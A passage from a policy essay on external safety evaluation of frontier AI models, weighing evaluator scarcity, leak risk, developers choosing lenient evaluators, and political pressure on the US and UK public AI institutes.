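Spare capacity could waste the time of scarce experts. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of the most capable models, including staff at public institutes. If a public body hired 50 people from this group, the field would gain no capacity. Two full assessments of one model could also take experts away from risks that nobody has examined. This objection is weaker against named substitutes and better records, which need fewer people. It would also weaken if universities and large consulting companies trained new evaluators.

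With more evaluators, more people would also hold developers' secrets. If each organisation with access had a 2 percent chance of a serious leak each year, independent of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4 percent with two organisations and almost 10 percent with five. A substitute that had agreed its terms but not yet received any files would add much less risk. A developer could reduce the risk further by letting evaluators read the most sensitive material only at its offices.

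A developer with more evaluators to choose from could look for a lenient one. Newton, Wang and Wilkins found that companies corrected their accounts more often where auditors faced more competition, which is a reason to take this risk seriously. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by an auditor with a business interest in the rules, warns that auditors who don't do the work properly can undercut those who do.

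Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to discourage this. They also recommend research into other ways of paying evaluators, such as an industry levy or payment by insurers. A regulator could also assign evaluators to developers, so that developers could not exploit the choice of evaluator, however many evaluators there were.

Public evaluators avoid commercial pressure but not political pressure. The American centre began as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn it into a "pro-innovation" body (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). Its duties now include defending American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and its focus areas in March 2026 included promoting the adoption of American AI (NIST, 2026). A body with these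 aims might hesitate to publish findings that would embarrass a leading American developer.

The centre may also move closer to the president's staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, citing problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. The move could speed up decisions, but it would make the centre's independence harder to defend.

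Britain's institute is also close to ministers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the AI Security Institute. When the government renamed the institute, it said the institute would focus on the most serious risks and not work on bias or freedom of speech, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*. A narrower remit may help a small staff do better work, but the change shows that ministers can decide which risks a public evaluator examines.

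A careless public evaluator would be difficult to punish. A fine would only move public money around, and closing the evaluator would remove the fallback that made it possible to punish private ones. If the public evaluator also regulated private evaluators, it would have to judge work that it might later take over.

The government could dismiss the body's leaders, but a minister could use the same power against leaders who published unwelcome findings. A separate inspector that reported to the legislature would be safer. Another country's institute could also repeat some of the assessments. In July 2025, eight countries and the European Commission announced a joint exercise on testing AI agents, according to Brundage and colleagues. But for the most secret tests, a government might not give foreign evaluators the access they needed to find the domestic body's mistakes.
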